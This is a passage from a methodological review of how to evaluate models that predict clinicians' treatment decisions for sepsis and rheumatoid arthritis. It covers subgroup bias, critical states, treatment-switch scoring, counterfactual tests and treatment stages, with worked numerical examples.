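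The main weakness is that the grouping uses data from the whole stay. A clinician choosing a dose in the eighth hour can't yet know the patient's group. The dose can also affect the group, because vasopressors raise blood pressure, which is part of the score. Comparing outcomes within groups that treatment helped to form can give badly wrong answers.

Suppose that 100 robust and 100 frail patients arrive in intensive care, and clinicians give a vasopressor to half of each group. Suppose also that the drug has no effect on survival, which is 90% for robust patients and 50% for frail ones, but does improve the early-warning score. Robust patients' scores all improve fast with or without the drug, while frail patients' scores improve fast only if they receive it.

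| | Improved fast | Did not improve fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received the drug | 50 robust, 50 frail: 70% survived | nobody |
| Did not receive it | 50 robust: 90% survived | 50 frail: 50% survived |

The correct comparison includes all patients, of whom 70% survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among those who improved fast, the drug appears to cut survival from 90% to 70%, because it made frail patients improve fast too, while the untreated patients who improved fast are all robust.

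The same selection can distort measures of fit. The correct probability of receiving the drug is 0.5 for every patient, but 67% of the fast improvers received it and none of the others did, so a correct model would look miscalibrated in both groups. Among the fast improvers, it would also have an AUROC of 0.5, while a wrong model that rated the drug as more likely for frail patients would reach 0.75.

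The example is extreme because a single treatment determines which group each frail patient falls into. In the real data, one four-hour dose usually changes an average taken over a stay of up to 72 hours only slightly, so the grouping is tolerable for describing where a model predicts well or badly. It is much riskier for comparing outcomes, because all the doses together can change a patient's course considerably.

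Luo and colleagues compared estimated outcomes within these groups. In one group of fast improvers, a reinforcement-learning policy beat an imitation model on nearly every measure, and they took this as a sign that such methods can find better treatment for some patients. The bias in the example could affect that conclusion. They suggest grouping patients by initial state as an alternative, which would avoid this bias.

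### Which information matters in which group

Matsson and colleagues compared logistic regression, given six hand-built states, with a prototype model given the full history. The table shows, as a percentage, how far the AUROC of logistic regression fell below the prototype model's. The paper reports results for groups 1 and 6, where patients changed fastest, and groups 3 and 4, where the average change was small. The last column applies the same calculation to the paper's pooled results.

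| State given to logistic regression | Group 1 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 6 | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current observations | 12.5 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Previous treatment | 10.5 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Both, plus running totals | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| The same, plus one earlier step | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
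| The same, plus two earlier steps | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Logistic regression using only the previous treatment does worst in the two fast-changing groups, probably because, as Matsson and colleagues note, treatment varies more in these patients. When a patient's blood pressure is falling, the dose from four hours ago predicts the next one poorly. Pooling the groups gives a shortfall of 7.3%, which is close to the figures for groups 3 and 4 but hides the 10.5% shortfall in group 1.

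The pattern reverses for the model that uses only current observations, whose shortfall is larger in groups 3 and 4. Clinicians often repeat the last dose when a patient's condition barely changes, so a model without that dose as an input does much worse on these patients. The omission matters less when a patient is changing fast, because the last dose is then less informative. The previous treatment alone still gives a smaller shortfall than current observations alone in all four groups, but the difference is only 2.0 percentage points in group 1 and 2.6 in group 6, compared with 6.2 for all patients.

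Once the state contains both the last dose and the vital signs, the shortfall is between 3.2% and 4.0% in all four groups. The model can use the last dose when the patient is stable and the vital signs when the patient is not. Adding totals and earlier steps reduces the shortfall to between 2.1% and 2.9%. Logistic regression is then slightly closer to the prototype model in the fast-changing groups than in the others, but the differences are less than one percentage point and may be sampling error.

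### Is the shortfall due to missing history?

Two differences between the models could explain the remaining 2% to 3%. The prototype model has the patient's full history instead of a hand-built summary, and it also contains a neural network, which can represent more complicated relationships than logistic regression can. Matsson and colleagues also gave the same hand-built states to a plain neural network, so the pooled sepsis results can partly separate the two effects.

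| State | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current observations | 82.1 | 84.1 |
| Previous treatment | 88.0 | 91.1 |
| Both | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| Both, plus totals and two earlier steps | 92.3 | 95.5 |

The prototype model with full history scores 94.9, and a neural network given only the current observations and the last treatment scores 94.7. Logistic regression with those same two inputs scores 3.4 points below the neural network. With the richest hand-built state, the neural network beats the prototype model. So most of the shortfall of logistic regression given current observations and the last treatment seems to come from its simplicity, and little from missing history.

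Even the score from the previous treatment alone depends partly on the type of model. In the sepsis task, the neural network closes 3.1 of the 6.9 points between logistic regression and the prototype model without any extra information. In the arthritis task, all three types of model scored the same when given only the previous treatment. The tasks may differ because of how their data represent the previous treatment. In arthritis it is one of eight classes, so a model can learn separate probabilities for each. In sepsis it is a pair of doses, which logistic regression has to relate to 25 possible actions using linear terms.

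Matsson and colleagues do not report the plain neural network's score in each NEWS2 group, so this check works only for the pooled data. Reading down a column of the subgroup table also holds the model type constant. Every figure in a column compares logistic regression with the same prototype model on the same patients, so the figures differ between rows only because logistic regression was given different inputs.

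Adding current observations to the previous treatment reduces the shortfall by 6.9 and 6.0 percentage points in groups 1 and 6, but only by 3.2 and 2.7 in groups 3 and 4. Current observations therefore reduce the shortfall about twice as much when the patient's condition is changing fast. Then adding totals and two earlier steps reduces it by a further 1.0 to 1.3 points in every group.

Matsson and colleagues conclude that the benefits of a richer state are pronounced for subgroups. This is true when current observations are added to the previous treatment, but their table gives little reason to think that a longer history matters more for fast-changing patients than for others.

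### Low scores where clinicians disagree

A model can score badly in a subgroup because those patients are more often in states that are hard to predict, not because the model is bad. Suppose that at each of two hospitals a model is right 95% of the time in stable states and 60% of the time in unstable ones. If unstable states account for 10% of decisions at the first hospital and 40% at the second, the model's accuracy is 91.5% at the first and 81% at the second. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted evaluations alongside the ordinary ones to control for such differences. If the analyst weights the second hospital's decisions so that unstable states carry 10% of the total weight, the model scores 91.5% at both hospitals.

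Clinicians may also treat similar patients differently. If half of them would add a drug in a given state and half would not, the correct probability is 0.5, and no model using that state can be right more than half the time on average. A low score then reflects differences in practice, and replacing the model won't raise it.

For this reason, a fair evaluation compares the model with a stronger one on the same patients. Suppose logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.70 in one subgroup and 0.85 in another, while the best available model reaches 0.71 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Logistic regression scores lower in the first subgroup, but it has more left to learn in the second. Ideally, both models get the same inputs, so that the gap measures only the performance lost by using a simple model. A separate comparison, with the same type of model and richer inputs, measures the performance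 lost by leaving information out.

Comparing a model with very simple rules also shows whether the model has learned anything about a group. Luo and colleagues report errors for an imitation model and for five rules that ignore the patient's condition, such as never treating or always giving the maximum dose. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical miss that counts large misses more heavily. The units are millilitres per four hours for fluids and micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressors.

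| Patients | Fluids, best simple rule | Fluids, imitation model | Vasopressors, best simple rule | Vasopressors, imitation model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 3, less fluctuation | 457 | 409 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Group 6, less fluctuation | 627 | 554 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Group 6, more fluctuation | 1,091 | 953 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

For fluids, the model's skill is about the same in the top and bottom rows, where it improves on the best simple rule by 11% and 13%. Its error is more than twice as large in the bottom row, whose patients are worsening erratically, but so is the simple rule's. For vasopressors, the model has its smallest error in the bottom row, yet it does no better there than a rule that never gives the drug. Its largest error is in the middle row, where it improves most on the simple rule.

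When a strong model predicts poorly, it is hard to tell why. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) used hourly data from 33,779 intensive-care patients to train transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis up to six hours ahead. The predictions explained little of the variation in doses, especially several hours ahead, and fluids were harder to predict than vasopressors.

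They suggest that the amount of fluid depends more on the individual clinician than the vasopressor dose does. They also note that vasopressor doses are more often zero, which makes them easier to predict, and that their models had trouble with the wide range of fluid doses. A low score from a strong model may therefore reflect varied practice, or the clinicians may have been responding consistently to something that the records leave out.

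Records that identify the clinician can help separate these explanations. Suppose doctors add a TNF inhibitor for half the patients in each of two regions (sets of similar patients). In region A, half the doctors add it 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. In region B, every doctor adds it 50% of the time. A policy model that doesn't know who the doctor is gives a probability of 0.5 in both regions and scores equally poorly, even though the doctors' habits differ only in region A.

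The algorithm by Lim and colleagues looks for regions like A. It works on yes-or-no decisions:

1. Fit a model of the average decision for each kind of patient, ignoring who decided.
2. For each doctor, average the differences between the actual decisions (1 or 0) and the model's predictions.
3. Put the doctors whose average is zero or higher in one group, G.
4. Fit a second model, using all patients, to find those for whom the doctors in G exceed the prediction most, and keep a set share of all patients as the new region.
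5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, now averaging in step 2 only over patients in the current region, until the region stops changing.

The quantity that the algorithm tries to make large is

Q = average over the region of (decision − predicted probability) × (1 if the doctor is in G, otherwise 0)

In region A, doctors in G exceed the prediction by 0.3 and see half the patients, so Q is 0.15. In region B, Q should be zero, but if doctors have few patients each, some will be above average by luck, and step 3 will select them. If every doctor in region B had nine patients, chance alone would give a Q of about 0.07.

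This is a practical concern, because one of Lim and colleagues' medical datasets has over 400 doctors with fewer than nine patients each on average. To address it, they shuffle the doctors among the patients at random and rerun the algorithm, which shows how large Q gets when treatment does not depend on the doctor. They also check the region on patients held out from the search. In data on first-line diabetes treatment, the algorithm found variation that fitted existing clinical knowledge.

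The method assumes that the recorded variables include everything that affects both which doctor a patient sees and what the doctor decides. If one rheumatologist takes the most severe cases and the records don't show severity, their ordinary response to sicker patients will look like a personal habit. Lim and colleagues advise treating the regions as hypotheses to test on independent data, and leave clinical experts to judge whether the variation is bad.

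*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports that discharge prescriptions for the same type of stroke vary substantially across 20 South Korean stroke centres. This variation would affect the fit of any model that pools the centres. The paper also breaks down its results by stroke severity, but that breakdown covers treatment effects, not how well a model predicts prescriptions.

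Suppose two hospitals of equal size treat identical patients, but one prescribes a drug to 90% of them and the other to 30%. A model without hospital as an input predicts 60% for everyone. Its pooled calibration is perfect, but its predictions are 30 percentage points too low at the first hospital and 30 too high at the second. Its AUROC within each hospital is 0.5, and would still be 0.5 if it predicted the correct rate for each. A breakdown by hospital therefore needs to include calibration as well as AUROC.

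## Scoring at critical states

A critical state is one in which the treatment decision matters more than usual. To score a policy model at critical states, an analyst first needs a rule for finding them in the records. Researchers have used four:

- The clinician switched the treatment.
- Clinicians gave similar patients different treatments.
- The expected outcome differs greatly between the possible treatments.
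- Some of the possible treatments lead to a state from which the patient is unlikely to recover.

Matsson and colleagues used treatment switches to identify critical states in their arthritis task. This rule is the easiest to apply because it only requires comparing each treatment with the previous one, but the result depends on how finely treatments are divided. A change from one TNF inhibitor to another doesn't count as a switch under their eight drug classes, while a modest increase in fluids can count as one in the sepsis task, which has 25 dose combinations.

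### States where clinicians disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, looked for states in which clinicians treated similar patients differently, which they call decision points. They reasoned that records can support a recommendation only where clinicians have tried more than one treatment. Their data covered 15,653 intensive-care stays in which the patient's systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) fell below 90. They divided each stay into hours, and in each hour the patient received fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. Their rule has six steps:

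1. Describe each patient-hour by the 20 recorded features that best predict treatment.
2. Learn a weight w_j for each feature j, so that features that help to predict treatment count for more.
3. Calculate the similarity of two states x and x′ as exp(−Σ_j (w_j (x_j − x′_j))²), which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they differ.
4. Treat two states as neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.95.
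5. Call a treatment valid in a state if at least 20 of its neighbours received it.
6. Call the state a decision point if more than one treatment is valid.

They chose the values 0.95 and 20 by trying several pairs and keeping the one that best predicted treatment from the neighbours. They then grouped the decision points into 33 clusters, few enough for intensive-care doctors to inspect one by one. Decision points were common. The largest cluster alone held 117,730 of them, about a fifth of all patient-hours in the training data.

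Because the threshold is a fixed count of 20, the rule favours common conditions over rare ones, and a larger database will produce more decision points even if practice is the same. A state with 5,000 neighbours, of which 4,980 received no treatment and 20 received fluids, is a decision point, although clinicians agreed 99.6% of the time. A state with 38 neighbours, split evenly between fluids and vasopressors, is not a decision point, because neither treatment reaches 20. Requiring a minimum share of neighbours as well as a minimum number would exclude states like the first, but states like the second could only be included with more data.

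### States where the choice affects the outcome

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor studied how one learning program can teach another when it can give advice only a limited number of times. They found that the same amount of advice can have different effects depending on when the teacher gives it, so a teacher with a small budget would do well to save its advice for states where the choice of action matters.

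Measuring how much a choice matters requires an action value, Q(s, a). This is the total reward expected if a patient in state s receives treatment a and a given policy chooses all later treatments. The simplest measure is the gap between the best treatment and the worst. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. They call a state critical if

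max_a Q(s, a) − average over a of Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold that the analyst chooses. In such a state, acting at random would do much worse than acting well.

The two measures can disagree widely when there are many treatments. Suppose 24 of the 25 dose combinations in sepsis give a patient a 90% chance of survival and one gives 10%. The best combination beats the worst by 80 percentage points but beats the average by only 3.2. If only one combination gives 90% and the other 24 give 10%, the gap to the average is 76.8 points. The measure by Huang and colleagues therefore identifies states with one good option among many bad ones but misses states with one lethal option among many safe ones.

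Huang and colleagues also propose a definition that needs only the policy's probabilities. A state is critical if those probabilities have low entropy, meaning that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This is nearly the reverse of the rule by Zhang and colleagues, under which agreement makes a state unimportant. The low-entropy definition made sense for the robots because their policies were trained with a bonus for acting randomly, so a policy became less random only where that increased its total reward. Clinicians have no such bonus, and they may all choose the same drug because it is vital, or because a guideline or habit favours it over an equally good one. Even for robots, Huang and colleagues found the definition based on action values more reliable.

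Critical states were meant to help people judge a policy by watching what it does in them. In a 72-person study using the video game Pong, participants trusted a policy significantly less after seeing it take a wrong action in a critical state. Leaving a critical state out of the set did not significantly change their ratings. Doctors who review a policy this way may likewise notice a wrong dose more easily than a missing state.

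### Treatments that lead to a dead end

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They trained a neural network to estimate Q_D(s, a), an action value with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. On this scale, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest chance of death that remains after treatment a, assuming the best possible treatment from then on. They use it to limit how often a policy may choose each treatment:

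π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leaves a patient with at least an 80% chance of death, a policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. A separate network, with a reward of +1 for survival, provides a check on the estimated chance of death.

A state just before a dead end is critical for scoring because some treatments lead to the dead end and others do not. The dead end itself is not critical in this sense, because no decision can help the patient any more. Fatemi and colleagues make the same point with an invented example, in which the states next to the dead ends may offer the last chance to avoid failure. Q_D is defined assuming the best later care, so it does not reflect mistakes that the next dose can correct.

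The method was applied to 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died. A red flag meant that one network's estimated chance of death was above 25% or the other's estimated chance of survival was below 75%. More than 12% of treatments given 24 hours before death had a red flag, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. In patients whose first flag came well into their stay, the estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag.

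A 25% threshold is far below certainty of death, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as a true dead end. The low false positive rate shows that flagged patients were much more likely to die, but not that a different treatment would have saved them.

### Two hard cases

A patient in septic shock may already be on a vasopressor that keeps their blood pressure from collapsing. Every clinician continues the drug, and stopping it would be fatal.

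Suppose an arthritis patient's TNF inhibitor has failed, and half of rheumatologists would switch the patient to a non-TNF biologic and half to a JAK inhibitor. Suppose also that the two drugs are equally effective and equally safe for this patient.

| Rule for a critical state | Vasopressor that everyone continues | Two equally good arthritis drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinician switched treatment | missed | included |
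| Similar patients received different treatments | missed | included |
| Outcomes differ between treatments | included, if the estimates are right | left out, if the estimates are right |
| Some treatments lead to a dead end | included, if the estimates are right | left out, if the estimates are right |

If "critical" means that a wrong choice would harm the patient, the switch rule and the disagreement rule get both cases wrong. The other two rules get both cases right in principle, but they depend on estimates that the records may not support.

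In the sepsis case, nobody stopped the vasopressor, so the records contain no outcomes for stopping it in that state, and a network has to extrapolate from other patients. Clinicians stop vasopressors when patients have recovered, which would make stopping look safe. They also stop them when a patient who is already dying moves to comfort care, which would make stopping look like the cause of death. The data used by Fatemi and colleagues include such cases, because their definition of death covers patients whom staff disconnected from life support and patients who asked for treatment to end.

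In the arthritis case, random error can create a gap where none exists, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If 25 treatments were equally good, and each estimated survival rate had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest estimate would typically exceed the average by about ten points. With only two treatments, the false gap would average about three points.

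Records alone therefore do not reliably identify the lethal state. But clinicians can describe it because they know what the drug is for, and an analyst can then score the model on every patient who fits their description.

### The problem with scoring only at switches

Suppose an analyst tests two models on whether they predict a treatment switch at each of 1,000 patient visits, 100 of which involve a switch.

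| | Cautious model | Eager model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches predicted, out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 900 repeats | 40 | 500 |
| Share of predicted switches that happened | 60% | 14% |

The eager model correctly predicts 80 of the 100 observed switches, compared with 60 for the other model. But it also predicts a switch at more than half the visits where the patient stayed on the same treatment, and a score restricted to switches doesn't count these false alarms. Scoring only the visits where treatment stayed the same would have the opposite bias and favour a model that copies the last treatment.

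A test of whether a model predicts when patients switch treatment must include patients who did not switch. The test can still focus on important visits if the analyst selects them using facts known before the decision. For example, it could include all patients who take only conventional drugs and have high disease activity, whether or not they then switched.

Restricting AUROC to switches causes a different distortion. Suppose half of patients take drug X and half take drug Y, and a model correctly gives everyone a 90% chance of staying on their current drug. The model then gives patients who switch from Y to X a 10% chance of taking X, and those who switch from X to Y a 90% chance. The AUROC for drug X at switches is therefore 0, the worst possible score, although all the probabilities are correct.

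The evaluation is flawed because it includes only switches, which rules out the current drug, while the model's probabilities still allow for it. If the analyst removes the current drug and rescales the remaining probabilities, the model gives the other drug a probability of 1 for each patient and scores a perfect AUROC.

### Whether to switch and what to switch to

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson and colleagues build this separation into the model. One decision tree, fitted to all decisions after the first, estimates the probability p_s that the patient switches. Another tree, fitted only to switches, estimates a probability q(k) for each treatment k. That tree can give some probability to the patient's current treatment, because a leaf may contain patients who came from different drugs. The model removes that probability and rescales the rest:

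q̃(k) = q(k) / (1 − q(current treatment)), for every k other than the current treatment

The two parts combine as follows:

p(A_t = k) = 1 − p_s, if k is the current treatment

p(A_t = k) = p_s × q̃(k), if k is any other treatment

The patient with five visits is on methotrexate plus a TNF inhibitor. Suppose the switch tree gives a 0.3 chance of a change, and the treatment tree gives 0.25 to the current combination, 0.5 to methotrexate alone and 0.25 to all other options. Once the current combination is excluded, methotrexate alone has two thirds of the remaining probability and the other options have one third. Multiplying these shares by 0.3 gives final probabilities of 0.2 for methotrexate alone and 0.1 for the other options, with 0.7 for staying on the current combination.

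Log loss divides in the same way. If the clinician goes back to methotrexate alone, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Of this, −ln 0.3 = 1.20 comes from the low predicted probability of a switch, and −ln(2/3) = 0.41 comes from uncertainty about the new drug. If the patient stays on the combination, only the switch part counts. An analyst can therefore report the loss for whether to switch over all visits, which includes false alarms, and the loss for what to switch to over the observed switches. This works for any model that gives probabilities, including one that wasn't fitted in two separate parts.

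The three-tree combination that outperformed a single tree in arthritis consists of the two-part model and a tree for the first treatment in each sequence. Matsson and colleagues also tested the two-part model alone, which shows how much of the gain came from separating the two questions.

| Model | Arthritis AUROC | Arthritis calibration error | Sepsis AUROC | Sepsis calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
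| Single tree | 92.0 | 2.7% | 86.9 | 0.4% |
| Separate trees for whether and what | 92.8 | 2.6% | 86.0 | 0.5% |
| The same, plus a tree for the first treatment | 94.9 | 1.3% | 86.8 | 0.5% |

In arthritis, separating the two questions raised AUROC by 0.8 points and barely changed calibration. Adding a tree for the first treatment raised AUROC by another 2.1 points and halved the calibration error, so most of the improvement came from predicting the first treatment rather than switching. The first treatment is fairly easy to predict because it is usually a TNF inhibitor.

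In sepsis, modeling whether to change treatment separately from what to change it to lowered AUROC by 0.9 points. Matsson and colleagues explain that clinicians adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously, so their decisions do not divide naturally into these two steps. A rheumatologist who sees a patient every few months is more likely to decide in two steps.

These scores are pooled, so a large improvement at switches could barely change them. They do not show how much better the two-part model predicts switches, or whether any improvement came from predicting when patients switch or which drug they switch to. The trees make both patterns easier to read. Patients who switch from a TNF inhibitor alone, or from conventional drugs, most often move to a TNF inhibitor in combination. Those who were on no DMARD most often start a TNF inhibitor alone.

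### Arthritis patients who changed treatment

In their comparison of history representations, Matsson and colleagues examined how large a decision tree must be to predict treatment well at switches. For each of four states, they trained 500 trees with random settings, grouped them by number of leaves, and plotted the best AUROC in each group. A tree given current observations, the previous treatment and running totals needed about 30 leaves to approach the best result. A tree given only the previous treatment, which has just eight possible values, can have no more than five to ten leaves.

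Matsson and colleagues consider a tree of that size less suitable for explaining practice as a whole, but it can still help with one patient at a time. If the tree is balanced, reaching any leaf takes about five questions.

The figure of 30 is rough. It comes from one split of the data, whereas the paper's main results are averages over five splits. Chance also affects the result because the best of many trees is picked in each group, particularly in groups with more trees. The score covers only observed switches, so it would not penalize a tree for predicting too many switches.

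Matsson and colleagues also compared logistic regression, given current observations and the previous treatment, with a recurrent neural network given the full history. For most switches, the two models predicted the same treatment. Where they differed, logistic regression often predicted one of two more common choices, a TNF inhibitor in combination or conventional drugs only, instead of a non-TNF biologic in combination. Matsson and colleagues conclude that using too simple a state or model may reduce precision in rare cases.

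This comparison measures how often the two models agree with each other, not with clinicians. The neural network may have been wrong at some of the switches where the models differed. Where they agreed, both may have predicted that the patient would stay on the old treatment, which is always wrong at a switch. The pattern is still plausible for such a rare treatment, but we would need to compare each model with the recorded treatments to know how many rare prescriptions logistic regression misses.

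### Changing the patient's condition

Another way to test a model is to change one fact about a patient and see whether the recommended treatment changes as it should. This can test the model in states that the records cover poorly, including those where all clinicians agree, if someone knows the right response in advance.

Cho, Zhang and Chunara (2026), in *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, apply the idea to language models. Their benchmark, ClinPivot, takes its facts from a database of links between diseases and drugs. A program picks a disease and a suitable drug, then writes a short case with an added fact that may rule the drug out. It works out a new correct answer from the database and offers up to six drugs to choose from. The 20,000 cases use five kinds of added fact:

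| Added fact | Cases | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allergy | 5,653 | change drug |
| Interaction with a current medicine | 5,201 | change drug |
| History of a disease that rules the drug out | 3,379 | change drug |
| Current illness that rules the drug out | 3,327 | change drug |
| A tempting drug with weaker support for this disease | 2,440 | keep the original drug |

The last kind is needed because a model that always changed its answer would otherwise score well. Including patients who stayed on treatment serves the same purpose when scoring treatment switches.

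Cho and colleagues tested six models on 2,015 cases about diseases held back from the training set. They compared the results with scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model | MedQA | ClinPivot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT o1 | 96.5% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.2% | 61.9% |

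Newer models have since overtaken these, so the scores are more useful for judging the test than for judging current language models. DeepSeek R1 came second on MedQA but second to last on ClinPivot, which suggests that exam scores are a poor guide to this skill. Training Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on ClinPivot-style decision cases raised its score from 62.5% to 70.9%, while training it instead on similar facts written as questions and answers lowered its score to 61.1%.

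The 30-point average drop from MedQA to ClinPivot may reflect more than models' failure to change a decision. The two tests cover different material, and Cho and colleagues do not report how often the models chose correctly before the added fact, so a model might fail because it never knew a suitable drug. The options marked wrong can also include other drugs that the database lists for the disease without ranking them, so some may be reasonable answers. A language model screened the cases for consistency and removed 13% of them, but Cho and colleagues say the benchmark still needs broader clinical review.

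A more direct measure is how often a model avoids the original drug once the added fact rules it out. For Qwen3-8B, this rate rose from 41.4% to 61.8% with training on decisions. The 41.4% rate is hard to reconcile with the model's overall accuracy of 62.5%. Cases where the added fact rules out the original drug make up 88% of the full benchmark, and a correct answer to them must avoid that drug. If the test set has the same mix, accuracy could not exceed about 49%, even if the model got every other case right. The test set may have a very different mix, or the measure may be stricter than its description.

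In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented at the AMIA medical informatics symposium in November 2026, Ren and Liao alter the records of real sepsis patients. They use "toxic mimicry" to mean copying a pattern of care that would harm other patients. Their example is withdrawing vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe shock, is often very high in these patients, and the records have no label for the change in goals. A model could learn from these records that high lactate calls for less treatment.

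Ren and Liao compared two transformers. One takes the patient's past doses as input and is trained to predict what clinicians gave. The other is not given past doses and is trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. In the main test, Ren and Liao set each patient's lactate to the same value in all six four-hour steps, left everything else unchanged, and recorded the recommended doses. They repeated this for 15 values, from very low to very high. They also added random noise to creatinine, a marker of kidney function, and tested whether falling blood pressure led to a steeper rise in the recommended vasopressor dose when heart rate and lactate rose too.

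| | Model with past doses | Model without past doses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated policy value | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Change in dose when creatinine is noisy | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Steeper response when heart rate and lactate also rise | no | yes |

The model with past doses looks better on both usual scores but worse on all three tests. As lactate rose, its recommended treatment fell to about 15% below the starting level before partly recovering. The other model's recommended treatment rose at every step, by about 10% in total. Ren and Liao describe the fall as a reduction in vasopressors, but their measure combines vasopressors with fluids, so the fall could have come from fluids alone.

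Some of the altered patients could not exist. In the sepsis data that Matsson and colleagues took from the same database, half of patients started with a lactate between 1.2 and 2.5. The test starts at two standard deviations below the mean, which is therefore probably a negative lactate unless Ren and Liao transformed the values first. At the high end, the test combines extreme lactate with the blood pressure and past doses of patients who may have been only mildly ill. The creatinine test is also debatable, because clinicians have reason to consider kidney function when they give fluids.

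The lactate and blood-pressure results come from one training run of each model. The models also differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show whether leaving out past doses caused the difference in results. Ren and Liao did not identify the comfort-care patients, so their explanation for the falling doses remains untested. Finding those patients in the clinical notes, removing them and retraining the model would test this explanation directly.

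Even if the explanation is right, the pattern would be a fault only in a model that recommends treatment, where it could endanger patients whom doctors are still trying to save.

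## Scoring by stage of treatment

A policy model can predict treatment well in the middle of a hospital stay but badly in the first hours. To check for this, an analyst groups the test decisions by treatment stage and scores each group separately. The stage is usually the time step number for sepsis patients in intensive care, but for long-term illnesses the analyst first has to define the stages.

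### Three meanings of stage

Suppose two arthritis patients started their first biologic drug two years ago and have visited the clinic every six months since, so both are now at their fifth visit. Patient A is still on the first drug and has been in remission for a year. Patient B has already tried a TNF inhibitor, a non-TNF biologic and a JAK inhibitor without success, and has high disease activity.

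| Definition of stage | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time since the first biologic | two years | two years |
| Number of drugs already failed | none | three |
| Phase of illness | sustained remission | active disease |

The two patients are at the same stage by time but not by the other definitions, and their clinicians face different decisions. Patient A's rheumatologist may consider lowering the dose, which the 2019 European guideline allowed in sustained remission, according to *An AI Approach to Identifying Novel Therapeutics for Rheumatoid Arthritis*. Patient B's rheumatologist has to find a fourth drug. A model's score at visit 5 averages over both kinds of decision.

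That guideline also used "phase", but to mean a step in the sequence of treatments. Patients moved to the next phase if they had not improved after three months, so a guideline phase is closer to a count of failed drugs than to a phase of illness. The difference matters because a phase of illness can return. If patient A relapses, the disease is active again, but time on treatment and the number of failed drugs can only go up.

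Counting treatments requires a rule for what counts as a new one. *Patterns in the sequential treatment of rheumatoid arthritis patients starting a b/tsDMARD* (Matsson, Solomon and colleagues, 2023) followed 6,015 US registry patients from their first biologic or targeted drug. It counted a therapy as new when patients changed drug class or stopped the conventional drugs taken alongside, but not when they switched from one TNF inhibitor to another. If patient B's three failed drugs had all been TNF inhibitors, this rule could put B at the same stage as A. The rule can also overstate how much a patient has tried. Of the 2,615 patients who reached a third therapy, 508 had started a TNF inhibitor, stopped it and started one again.

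Visit number is a poor substitute for time in these data. The registry recommends a visit every six months, but only 29% of patients had at least one in every six-month period. One patient's fifth visit can therefore come years later than another's.

The best definition of stage depends on the decision. The number of failed drugs works well for choosing the next drug, and the phase of illness for deciding whether to reduce a dose. Hours work well for sepsis, but they have to be counted from a chosen starting point. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, begin each record up to 28 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis. Step 1 can therefore come a day before onset for a patient who was already in intensive care, and after onset for one who arrived with sepsis.

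### The first hours of sepsis care

Matsson and colleagues plotted AUROC at each four-hour step of the sepsis task for decision trees given different states. The tree that received only the previous treatment predicted poorly in the early steps but well in later ones. Matsson and colleagues suggest this is because patients stabilise and clinicians then repeat the same doses.

The pooled score obscures the early weakness because only one of each patient's decisions, a median of 13, is the first. Over all steps, the tree that uses only the previous treatment reaches an AUROC of 90.6, compared with 85.2 for running totals and 78.2 for current observations. Someone who needs to know how clinicians begin treatment would choose the wrong state from these figures.

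Trees that use running totals outperform those that use current observations throughout the stay, which Matsson and colleagues take as a sign that history matters. Part of the advantage may come from timing, because totals of past doses can only grow and so indicate roughly how long treatment has lasted. At the first step, the running total equals the current observation because there is no history to add. Any advantage there must come from how the trees use the information, not from extra information about the patient.

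The time grid may also raise the score for copying the previous treatment at later stages. If a patient stays on one infusion rate for twelve hours, the data contain three decisions with the same dose, even if the clinician decided only once. A model that copies the last dose is scored as correct for each repeat.

### A missing dose recorded as zero

The low score at the first step also has a simpler cause. Matsson and colleagues set the missing earlier dose to zero, so a tree that receives only the previous dose has the same input for every patient at that step and gives them all the same probabilities. Its AUROC there is therefore 0.5, regardless of how clinicians made their choices.

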